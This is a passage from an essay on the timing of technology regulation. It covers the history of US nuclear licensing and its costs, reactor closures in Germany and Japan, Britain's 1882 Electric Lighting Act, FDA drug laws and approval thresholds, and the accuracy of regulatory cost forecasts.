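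Mirror bacteria differ from the 1974 case more than the shared setting suggests. Berg's colleagues paused experiments that laboratories could already do, whereas mirror bacteria are thought to be at least a decade away, so a ban on making them gives up little for now. The group of 38 included immunologists and ecologists, specialists that Asilomar lacked. Researchers in the 1970s could also learn by working with a weak strain they already understood. Immunologists can study the body's response to mirror molecules without making a living cell, but if the fear is correct, releasing even one hardy mirror bacterium could be irreversible.

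## Nuclear power, from promotion to strict licensing

American rules for nuclear power began loose in the 1950s and grew stricter for about thirty years, the opposite of what happened with the recombinant DNA guidelines. People who think governments act too late cite the early period, when one agency both promoted and licensed reactors, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. People who think governments are too cautious cite the years since, when new plants became so expensive that utilities burned coal instead, although coal smoke kills far more people than reactors do. Both complaints can be right, because they concern different years and different rules. Radioactive waste is a separate danger, and it kept nuclear power off the European Environment Agency's list of false alarms.

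### One agency with two tasks

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. It told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already made the country's nuclear weapons, to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, say the agency cared about safety but considered the industry's growth more urgent. In 1955 one of its commissioners, Willard Libby, feared that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

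The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed plants in two steps, a permit to build and a later licence to operate, so construction could begin before all the safety questions were settled. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC refused to show the report to the governor of Michigan. After its chairman had announced that he would attend the groundbreaking, the AEC approved construction by three votes to one.

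The reactor, Fermi 1, had an accident in 1966 when a loose metal plate blocked the flow of its liquid sodium coolant. The designers had added the plate late as a safety measure. Two of the 103 fuel assemblies melted, but no radiation escaped, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history of attempts to reform nuclear licensing.

Private insurers would cover at most $60 million of damage per reactor, and General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government covered more. Congress asked for an estimate of the harm an accident could cause. The resulting 1957 study, WASH-740, described a worst case in which the coolant escaped and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. In that case, about 3,400 people would die and property damage would reach $7 billion.

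The Price-Anderson Act of the same year added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at $560 million, or 8 per cent of the damage in that worst case. Economic models favour early rules where developers bear little of the harm they might cause, and the Act put reactor owners in that position. It also improved the licensing process by requiring public hearings and the publication of the advisory committee's reports.

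The possible $7 billion of damage justified stricter rules only if it was likely enough, and nobody knew how likely it was. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts several attempts to estimate that likelihood.

| Estimate | Chance of a major accident, per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Poll of experts, 1957 | About 1 in 1 million |
| Contractor using operating records, 1965 | No more than 1 in 500 |
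| Calculation from judgement and failure data, 1965 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| Draft of the Rasmussen study, 1974 | 1 in 17,000 |

If an accident would cause a loss of $7 billion, a yearly chance of 1 in a million gives an expected loss of $7,000 a year per reactor, which would justify almost no precautions, while a chance of 1 in 500 gives $14 million. The two 1965 calculations were part of an update of WASH-740, which also found that an accident at a larger reactor might kill 45,000 people. The AEC did not publish the update until 1973, when a lawyer for opponents of nuclear power threatened to sue.

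### The emergency cooling hearings

Utilities bought four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Many of the new designs would produce 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although nobody had operated one above about 200. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent while its caseload grew by about 600 per cent.

Reactor size mattered because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, this decay heat can melt the fuel. Engineers expected the containment building of a small reactor to hold even if the fuel melted, but in 1966 the advisory committee warned that the molten core of a large reactor might break through. The AEC decided to rely mainly on emergency cooling systems that would flood the core before it melted. It had hardly tested these systems, and it diverted money from a planned test reactor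 to its breeder programme.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho simulated a pipe break with an electrically heated core 9 inches long. Steam pressure kept the emergency cooling water out, and about 90 per cent of it escaped through the same break as the original coolant. The model was too small and too different from a real reactor to prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC had not expected the result, and it tried to keep the news even from the congressional committee that supervised it.

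In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules that in effect limited how hot a reactor could run. Critics attacked the rules, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories also had doubts. The hearings that followed took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages. The final rule differed only slightly from the interim rules.

The delayed test reactor began its experiments in 1978. Emergency water reached the core and kept it cooler than the official calculations had predicted. In 1988 regulators allowed companies to use more realistic calculations. The 1973 rule was therefore somewhat stricter than large pipe breaks required, though it was reasonable at the time. The more serious problem was that everyone had concentrated on large breaks.

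The AEC's rules were too weak to prevent serious damage to reactors, as Three Mile Island later showed, but mostly strong enough to protect the public. No member of the public is known to have died from radiation released in an accident at an American commercial reactor. Containment buildings, which the Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 lacked, are much of the reason. The AEC had rejected General Electric's proposal to relax containment requirements in exchange for better emergency cooling.

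### Rasmussen's estimate and Three Mile Island

In 1974 Congress divided the AEC and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had no duty to promote the industry. The NRC also inherited a study of accident risk led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT.

There had been too few major accidents to estimate their probability from experience, so Rasmussen's team calculated it from the failure rates of parts. The team used fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. For example, a household water heater bursts if its relief valve sticks and any one of three other parts fails to turn off the gas. If each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance of a burst is about 0.01 × 0.03, or 3 in 10,000. The weak point is the assumption of independence, because one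 event can disable several parts. In March 1975 a technician looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the cables. The fire burned for seven hours and nearly disabled all the safety equipment of one reactor at once.

The AEC had hoped the study would confirm that the chance of a meltdown was one in a million. Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 17,000 was about sixty times higher. The main contributors were small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several systems. Most of the accidents would do little harm outside the plant. The executive summary nevertheless compared reactors favourably with fires, dam failures and hurricanes, as if scientists knew all these risks equally well. After heavy criticism, the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

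Two months later, on 28 March, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let coolant escape. The instruments did not make this clear to the operators, who cut the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The accident closely resembled the kind Rasmussen had identified. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the lesson.

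American commercial reactors had by then run for a little over 400 reactor-years. The chance of at least one melted core by that date was about 1 in 40 if Rasmussen's estimate was right, and about 1 in 2,500 if the older one-in-a-million figure was right. One accident is not enough to establish the true rate, but it is strong evidence against the older figure.

The containment held during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The reactor held 66 million curies of radioactive iodine, of which fewer than 20 curies escaped. Studies over two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. About 144,000 people left the area, many of them because officials wrongly feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode.

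The NRC responded with stricter training and testing for operators, at least two resident inspectors at every plant, and an office to analyse mishaps across the industry. These rules were probably about right, but they came late, since the industry already had the reports from other plants. American plants ran at just over 60 per cent of their capacity in the 1980s and above 90 per cent by 2000, so the operating rules evidently did not stop them from running well. The companies' own efforts to improve also contributed to the rise.

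Regulators took longer to adopt a rule on another danger, the failure of a reactor's automatic shutdown system. In 1969 a consultant to the advisory committee warned that the system might not work when needed. General Electric put the odds of failure at less than 1 in 400 trillion, while a committee consultant thought 1 in 1,000 was reasonable. In February 1983 the system failed twice in four days at the Salem plant in New Jersey, though operators shut the reactor down by hand each time. The NRC adopted a rule in 1984.

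### Requirements that changed during construction

New rules for operators cost far less than new rules for half-built plants. If the requirements for fires, earthquakes or emergency cooling changed during construction, a company might have to tear out finished work. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the first reactor received its operating licence in 1976, six years after its construction permit. The second took thirteen years, from 1974 to 1987.

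The emergency planning rule that the NRC introduced after Three Mile Island let states obstruct finished plants. Owners had to prepare to evacuate everyone within 10 miles with the help of state and local authorities, and a state could refuse to take part. New York did this to the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which cost about $6 billion and never went into commercial operation.

The two-step licence had made such conflicts likely. It let builders start early, but regulators could still require changes based on what they learned during construction. By then the owners had already spent the money, which made changes harder to require, as Collingridge's dilemma would predict.

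### Radiation at low doses

Two other ideas affect how strict nuclear rules are. The first is the linear no-threshold assumption, under which the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose of radiation, however small:

R = k × D.

R is the added risk and D is the dose. Scientists estimate k from people who received larger doses, mainly the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A common value is 5 extra cancer deaths for every 10,000 people who each receive 1 rem. One rem is about three times the yearly dose from natural sources in the United States.

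In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at a laboratory funded by the AEC, warned that the permitted average dose of 0.17 rem a year would cause 17,000 additional cancers annually if all Americans received it. The modern value of k gives almost the same number of deaths for 200 million people. The warning was misleading mainly because it was unrealistic to suppose that all Americans would receive that dose. Most plants released less than 3 per cent of the permitted radioactivity in liquids and less than 1 per cent in gases, and the limits were calculated for somebody standing at the plant's boundary all year. Even so, the AEC proposed in 1971 to cut the permitted releases about a hundredfold, partly to reassure the public.

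Scientists disagree about whether very low doses cause any cancer, and counting cases is a hard way to settle the question. The NRC assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, which implies 50 extra deaths if 100,000 people each receive 1 rem. About 20,000 of those people would die of cancer anyway, and that number can easily vary by 250 through chance. A study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, by David Richardson and colleagues (2023), found that cancer deaths rose with accumulated dose, with no sign of a weaker effect at the lower doses. This supports the assumption for workers but can't confirm it for the far smaller doses outside a plant. In 2021 the NRC rejected petitions to abandon the assumption, but conceded that effects at very low doses are generally impossible to detect.

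The second idea is a standard called "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that plant operators must stay below the maximum doses and also keep trying to push doses lower. The dispute is about the word "reasonably". Someone can accept the linear assumption and still think the last reductions cost too much. The NRC's guidance values one person-rem avoided (one person receiving 1 rem less) at about $5,200, so a $1 million shield that saves workers 20 person-rem costs about ten times what the guidance would justify. Critics say inspectors and companies do not consistently stop at that point. In 2025 scientists at Idaho National Laboratory recommended no longer applying ALARA to doses below a fixed limit, to make reactors more competitive. Katy Huff, who ran the Energy Department's nuclear office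 under President Biden, wants longer studies of health effects first.

Changing ALARA would probably do little to lower the cost of a large plant, because most of the expensive requirements are meant to prevent or contain accidents.

### How much of the cost came from safety rules

The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in 1990 that constantly tightening regulation had quadrupled the real cost of an American nuclear plant. He attributed nearly the whole increase to the rules, without separating their effect from that of poor management or other changes in the same years.

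*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, excluding interest. American costs rose steeply even among reactors finished before Three Mile Island. Costs elsewhere mostly rose much less, and in South Korea they fell. The paper does not estimate how much of the American increase came from safety rules. Its results suggest that rising costs are not inevitable for nuclear power, and that something about American rules, companies or projects drove them up in the United States. Critics replied that nobody had independently audited the Korean figures, and that excluding interest hides the cost of delay.

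Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, found that costs in the United States rose as more plants were built for all four of the standard designs they examined. In three of them, the first plant was the cheapest. They then broke down the cost of one common design between 1976 and 1987 into 61 items. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 per cent of the increase. In the database they used, this was attributed to new safety rules, rework, inadequate preparation and low morale, but the data did not show how much each had added.

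Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the containment building to examine the causes more closely. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and they attribute about 30 per cent of that increase to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on the site. The building's direct cost was only 3 to 4 per cent of the cost of a plant, so it is a mistake to quote the 30 per cent as the share of nuclear costs due to regulation, as people sometimes do. Even for the building, the figure probably understates the effect of all safety rules, because they put stricter documentation and testing partly under research and development, along with a redesign whose aims included safety. Other causes had little to do with regulation. In one survey, workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools, materials or other crews.

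No study gives a trustworthy figure for the whole plant. Safety rules probably caused a substantial part of the increase, directly and through disruptive design changes, and poor construction management caused another substantial part.

### Why utilities stopped ordering

American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978, so orders had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

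Slower growth in demand was a large part of the reason. Electricity use had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, but after the 1973 oil crisis it grew at less than half that rate, and utilities found that they had planned far too many power stations. They cancelled coal plants as well, which nuclear safety rules cannot explain. High interest rates hurt reactors most, because they cost so much to build and earned nothing until they were finished. At 10 per cent interest, money spent at the start of a project costs 1.8 times as much after six years and 3.5 times as much after thirteen. Regulatory delays therefore did much more damage when interest rates were high, so the effects of regulation and finance are hard to separate completely.

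The same thing happened in the 2000s. By 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 reactors, but then demand stagnated and shale gas became cheap. Only two were completed, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Both were built under combined construction and operating licences, which were designed to prevent requirements from changing during construction, but the builders found 180 necessary design changes and had to send each one through the NRC's amendment process.

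The American rules for building nuclear plants in the 1970s and early 1980s were probably premature in part, because much of the rework and paperwork they required cost more than the reduction in risk was worth. This verdict is tentative because accidents were more likely than the Atomic Energy Commission had believed, and nobody knows how many the rules prevented.

### Deaths after reactors closed

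When a reactor closes, another power source has to replace it or people have to use less electricity. Either can cause deaths, and several economists have estimated how many.

Germany shut ten of its 17 reactors between 2011 and 2017 after the accident at Fukushima in Japan. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha trained a model on hourly records to predict how much each power station would produce at a given level of demand, then ran it as if the closed reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost power. An earlier version of the study put the additional deaths from air pollution at about 1,100 a year. The published version estimates the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from such deaths, and finds that only a large overestimate of the danger of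 reactors could justify that cost. The death estimates come from modelling and depend on the assumption that wind and solar power would have grown just as fast without the closures.

In Japan every reactor stopped within about three years of the Fukushima accident. Electricity prices rose by up to 38 per cent, with larger increases in regions that had relied more on nuclear power. In *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) found that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimate at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28 per cent of the population. If the rest of the country responded the same way, the total would be about 4,600. They conclude that stopping the reactors killed more people than the accident. That conclusion is less certain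 than the estimate for the 21 cities, because Fukushima prefecture attributes more than 2,300 deaths to the aftermath of the disaster, many of them among evacuees.

An American case involved safety regulation more directly. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority closed two nuclear plants, including Browns Ferry, because of safety problems. Edson Severnini reported in 2017 that coal plants replaced almost all the lost power, and that average birth weight fell by about 5 per cent where pollution rose most.

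Germany's closure of all its sound reactors was premature, because the added risk from coal was plainly larger than the danger removed. Japan is harder to judge. Its earlier rules were too weak, because they let the Fukushima plant operate behind defences far lower than the tsunami that struck it. Some reactors needed work before they could restart safely, but keeping all of them shut for years was probably still too strict. An expensive safety rule kills people only if it replaces nuclear power with something more dangerous, so these findings do not show that every such rule does.

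### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules. His order, published by the White House as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, contrasts the 133 completed reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 with the much smaller number since. It blames the NRC for the difference, although utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors by 1978. The order gave the NRC 18 months to finish the new rules, which must include an 18-month limit on deciding whether a new reactor may be built and operated (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025).

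Some of the change was already under way. A separate licensing route for advanced reactors, which the NRC completed in March 2026, came from a 2019 law. The NRC also took only 18 months to approve the technical case for building TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming, finishing nine months ahead of schedule.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page revision of its licensing rules. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, calls it perhaps the most consequential in a generation. The NRC also proposed to replace the principle of keeping radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) with a graded system that requires more protection as doses approach the limits. It kept the linear no-threshold assumption, and McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, reports that the dose limits would not change. The Energy Department had already dropped ALARA from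 its own rules in January.

The NRC finalised the first major reactor rule under the order on 22 October. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that companies may now support a commercial application with data from test reactors authorised by the Energy Department or the Pentagon. They must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain any differences in design or site. On 12 November the NRC announced it would limit the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to novel designs and important safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee could still examine a reactor as unfamiliar as Fermi 1. The main licensing and radiation rules were apparently unfinished when the order's deadline passed on 23 November.

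Longstreth and colleagues support several of these changes, including the narrower role for the committee, but warn that the NRC must remain visibly independent while the Energy Department promotes and tests new reactors. The President dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners in 2025, which worried some supporters of nuclear power in Congress. Faster licensing also does not speed up construction itself. At Vogtle and at an abandoned project in South Carolina, workers placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assumed.

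## Electricity and medicines, where the effect of a rule has been measured

The economists who studied reactor closures in Germany and Japan compared what happened with an estimate of what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. Researchers have rarely made this kind of comparison for early rules on a new technology, partly because it requires records that begin before the rule. Such records exist for the shares of British electrical companies in the 1880s and for new medicines in the United States.

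### Electric lighting in the 1880s

Many British engineers blamed the Electric Lighting Act of 1882 for the country's slow start in electricity. In September 1888 the engineer Killingworth Hedges agreed with those who called the Act a "boa-constrictor" and repeated a remark by Lord Herschell that people used electric light more in the South Sea Islands than in Britain.

Parliament was mainly worried about monopoly, which gas companies had long exploited, so the Act is only loosely comparable to a safety rule. Parliament assumed that town councils would eventually supply electricity. A private company could do so in the meantime, but after 21 years the council could buy it out, paying only the second-hand value of its equipment and nothing for its profits. Critics called this a scrap-metal price. A council could also obstruct a company's application without supplying any electricity itself.

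An earlier version of the bill was harsher, allowing companies only 15 years. One argument for that limit was that a patent gave its owner a monopoly for just 14 (Hansard, 3 August 1882). The Lords lengthened the period to 21 years. Sir John Jenkins objected, telling the Commons that 15 had been a compromise (Hansard, 14 August 1882).

In *The False Start*, Kennedy and Delargy (2025) checked the usual explanation against the records that investors used at the time. Their figures for how much money each company raised and how much it later paid its shareholders came from a yearbook of the London Stock Exchange, and their share prices came from a monthly publication of The Economist.

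| Year | Money raised by electrical companies (£ thousand) | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 518 | |
| 1881 | 150 | |
| 1882 | 2,157 | Parliament passes the Act in August; the leading company pays out its cash the same month |
| 1883 | 171 | |
| 1884 | 192 | |
| 1885 | 152 | |
| 1886 | 91 | |
| 1887 | 635 | Investors expect Parliament to relax the Act |
| 1888 | 745 | Parliament relaxes the Act in August |

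In 1882, 39 British ventures raised about £2.2 million between them. No other country raised nearly as much so early, and Thomas Edison had raised only about £370,000 by 1886. The British total then fell by 92 per cent in one year. Events at the largest company make it less clear that the Act caused this fall.

Anglo-American Brush sold arc lights for streets and large buildings. It and sixteen companies that had bought rights to its equipment accounted for 49 per cent of the money raised in 1882. In August its directors paid out all the cash Brush had received from those companies as a special dividend, and gave themselves bonuses based on it. In December they demanded more money from shareholders to repay bank loans they had never disclosed. By early 1884, shares on which investors had paid £8 were worth £1. All but one of the companies holding Brush's rights had gone into liquidation by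 the end of 1885, and their shareholders recovered less than a tenth of their money.

The timing of share prices suggests that this collapse did more damage than the Act. Shares in Robert Hammond's company, the most important of those using Brush equipment, peaked in June 1882. According to Gordon's critical 1890s essay, *The State and Electrical Distribution*, the Commons had ordered the bill to be printed on 3 April. Investors were therefore still bidding up the shares two months after they could read the bill, though its terms were not yet final. In an earlier study of share prices, *Shorting the Future?* (2020), Kennedy and Delargy concluded that regulation had an "imperceptible impact" on the industry's launch in 1882. They also note that 21 years seemed an appropriate period in Germany when it later faced the same question.

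Companies could also get round the Act. Councils' powers depended on their control of the streets, so a Liverpool company founded in 1883 ran its cables over the roofs without asking permission. The city bought the company in 1896 for £405,000, which gave shareholders a return of 9.3 per cent a year.

Kennedy and Delargy calculate an average return of 11.1 per cent a year for the companies that councils eventually bought, excluding three already in liquidation. They conclude that investors had been wrong to fear compulsory purchase. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because at least twelve of the seventeen companies on their list started after Parliament relaxed the Act. Companies then had 42 years before a council could buy them, and the council had to pay for a going business. The returns show that investors could accept the new terms, but they are a poor guide to the old ones, since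 the list leaves out any company that the old terms discouraged from starting.

The Act clearly did some harm. In 1884 nobody was supplying electricity under its terms, and many of the companies that issued shares after the 1888 amendment had been waiting for that change. Kennedy and Delargy call the regulation premature and, in their conclusion, blame both it and the crash for Britain's lag, although they attribute the lag "above all" to the collapse of Brush. They think the most lasting damage came from putting councils in charge, which kept electricity supply within town boundaries for decades while larger systems elsewhere became cheaper.

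They do not estimate how much money companies would have raised without the Act, and national totals cannot separate the Act's effect from that of the Brush dividend, because both came in the same month. Comparing towns with helpful councils to towns with obstructive ones would be more informative. On the present evidence, the Act was premature, because its terms were much stricter than the danger of monopoly required, but it probably explains less of the delay than its critics believed. Parliament relaxed the Act after six years, much sooner than it freed light vehicles from the Red Flag Act's rules.

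### Two drug disasters and three laws

The first national drug law in the United States, the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, mainly regulated labels. It banned false labels and required manufacturers to declare certain ingredients, such as alcohol and opium. It did not require anyone to test a medicine before selling it.

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison related to antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour and appearance but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because its label was false. Massengill had called it an elixir, which implied that it contained alcohol.

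Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. A company could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. The 1906 Act had been too weak. Congress had been considering a stronger law since 1933, so the 1938 Act was late.

Thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957, tested the new system. Doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea, and about 10,000 children were born with severe defects, typically missing or shortened limbs. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the evidence of safety incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. She had still not approved the drug when the German company withdrew it in November 1961.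 The American company had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors, and a small number of affected children were born in the United States.

In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments. Companies now had to show not only that a drug was safe but also, through controlled trials, that it worked. The amendments also ended automatic approval and tightened the rules for testing drugs on people.

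The requirement to prove effectiveness had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. An article (2024) in a magazine published by the Cato Institute, a think tank critical of regulation, points out that the FDA was still reviewing the drug and might well have approved it eventually. It cites two drug researchers who think the 1962 amendments would not have kept thalidomide off the market either. They have a point about animal tests, since most rats and mice do not develop these birth defects. But the new rules on trials would have made it harder to hand out samples so freely, and slower reviews might have kept the drug off the market until the reports arrived from Germany.

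### Counting the medicines that did not appear

In a 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman challenged the 1962 drug law by comparing the number of new medicines each year with the number predicted from earlier demand for medicines. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a critique of the FDA, his model matched the record well up to 1962 and predicted about 41 new drugs a year afterwards. The actual average for 1963–70 was 16, a shortfall of about 200 drugs over the eight years.

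Fewer new drugs would be a benefit if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman compared the money patients saved on ineffective drugs with the value of the effective ones they lost. He reasoned that if many of the older drugs had been useless, doctors would have stopped prescribing them as they gained experience. Sales of new drugs held up about as well before 1962 as after, so he concluded that the law had removed few bad drugs. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a profile in a libertarian magazine, reports that he put the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented. He also found that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug.

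The policy world gave such studies an "exceedingly chilly reception", according to a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website. Some of the objections were sound. Peltzman assumed that nothing else important changed in 1962, but thalidomide had just frightened doctors, patients and drug companies, who would have become more cautious under any law. The number of new drugs had also been falling since 1959. It fell too, though by less, in Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness. The law probably caused a substantial part of the American decline, but Peltzman attributed nearly all of it to the law.

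Peltzman's view that few older drugs were useless also looks doubtful. The 1962 law applied to drugs already on sale, so the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review those approved since 1938. By 1984 the agency had found 1,051 of 3,443 products, or 31 per cent, ineffective. Many of these were combinations of older ingredients, which Peltzman's main count of new chemical substances leaves out. Doctors had kept prescribing the ineffective products for years, which suggests their experience was a poor test of whether a drug worked.

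Officials added that the missing drugs were mostly minor variations on existing ones. That is hard to check because nobody knows what companies would have developed otherwise. Requiring proof of effectiveness was probably about right, but the FDA probably applied the requirement too strictly in its first decade. The judgment about strictness deserves little confidence because it depends on how useful the missing drugs would have been.

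### A different threshold for each disease

A more recent study estimates how strict the FDA should be. In a typical trial, half the patients receive the new drug and half receive a placebo or the existing treatment. A useless drug will sometimes do better by luck. The usual threshold for approval gives a useless drug a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. A stricter threshold lets fewer useless drugs through but also rejects more drugs that work, unless the trial is larger and therefore slower.

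Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, look for the threshold at which the two errors together do the least expected harm. This is the expected-cost test applied to both mistakes at once. An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) sets out the steps. They measure harm on a scale from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to its side effects, which they value at 0.07 per patient, using national data on harm from medical treatment. Rejecting an effective drug leaves patients with the disease, so that cost depends on how severe the disease is:

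severity = (D + Y) / (D + N).

D is the number of deaths from the disease in a year, N is the number of people living with it, and Y is the total disability they suffer, in years. The score is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The calculation also counts the harm to trial participants who take a useless drug, and the harm to everybody when a longer trial delays an effective one.

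If a drug is equally likely to work or not, the best cut-off for the trial result is

z = d/2 − ln(severity / 0.07) / d.

Here z is how far the drug must outperform the alternative, and d is how far an effective drug would be expected to outperform it. Both are measured in standard errors, the usual unit of chance variation. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the second term would be zero and the cut-off would lie halfway between the results expected from a useless drug and an effective one. The cut-off is lower for more severe diseases. The usual cut-off is 1.96. For pancreatic cancer, d is about 2.8 and the cut-off about 0.6, which a useless drug would pass 28 per cent of the time. For prostate cancer, d is about 4.3 and the cut-off about 2.25, which a useless drug would pass 1.2 per cent of the time.

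The 2015 version gives these results for six of the 25 diseases it covers.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Leukaemia | 0.21 | 6.4% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The 2019 version gives thresholds of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. By this measure, the standard threshold is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer. In the 2015 list, the standard threshold is too strict for 20 diseases and too lax for five. Any single verdict on whether the FDA is too cautious would therefore be wrong for many patients.

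The exact percentages are much less reliable than the direction. They are based on the assumptions that every drug has the same side effects and a 50 per cent chance of working. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if that chance were 60 per cent, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer would let through 51 per cent of useless drugs. If it were 10 per cent and the trial stayed the same size, the formula would give about 9 per cent. A looser threshold might lower the chance of a drug working by giving companies more reason to submit weak candidates. The calculation also leaves out the price of useless drugs and the possibility that patients take one instead of something better.

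In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on trials that use Bayesian statistics, the family of methods behind this calculation. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that the first approach the draft proposes for designing these trials is still to calibrate them to the usual rate of false approvals. Faster approval can bring large benefits when a disease is severe and common. *Peltzman Revisited*, which applies Peltzman's approach to recent cases, finds that the accelerated approval of covid vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

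### Whether rules cost what agencies predicted

People who call a rule too strict often rely on a forecast of its cost. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared such forecasts with later estimates for 28 rules, mostly American rules on pollution and workplace safety. Agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of only three.

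When a rule cost less than forecast, it had often done less than planned. Spending on a 1976 standard for coke ovens, for example, fell far below the forecast mainly because employers did not fully comply. The cost per unit of pollution removed is a fairer test of whether regulation is cheaper than feared. For rules made by the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the two main American agencies in the study, forecasts of this unit cost were too low about as often as too high.

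Forecasts of unit cost were consistently too high for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. Such rules let companies look for the cheapest way to cut pollution, and engineers often found methods that nobody had predicted. Before the United States introduced permits for sulphur dioxide, industry estimates of the cost of cutting emissions had reached $1,500 a ton. By the late 1990s a permit cost about $150.

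Some forecasts were very wrong. When American regulators set a limit for the pesticide hexachlorobenzene in cattle, they expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Farmers found ways to reduce the contamination and had to destroy only three cows.

A rule can also become cheaper because it is delayed. In a 1999 version of the study, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson note that an industry may win a postponement by predicting ruinous costs, then use the extra time to find a cheaper way to comply. The original forecast then looks absurd, though it might have been about right if the rule had taken effect at once. A low final cost is therefore poor evidence that an earlier rule would have cost as little.

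The sample has serious limits. Harrington and colleagues asked more than 50 experts for suggestions but could use only rules for which somebody had already made a detailed estimate of actual cost. Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 version used economic incentives, although such rules were a tiny fraction of all regulation. The estimates cover direct spending but not discouraged investment or inventions that never appeared, which were Peltzman's main concern. Even the "actual" costs are partly guesswork, because they depend on what companies would have spent without the rule.

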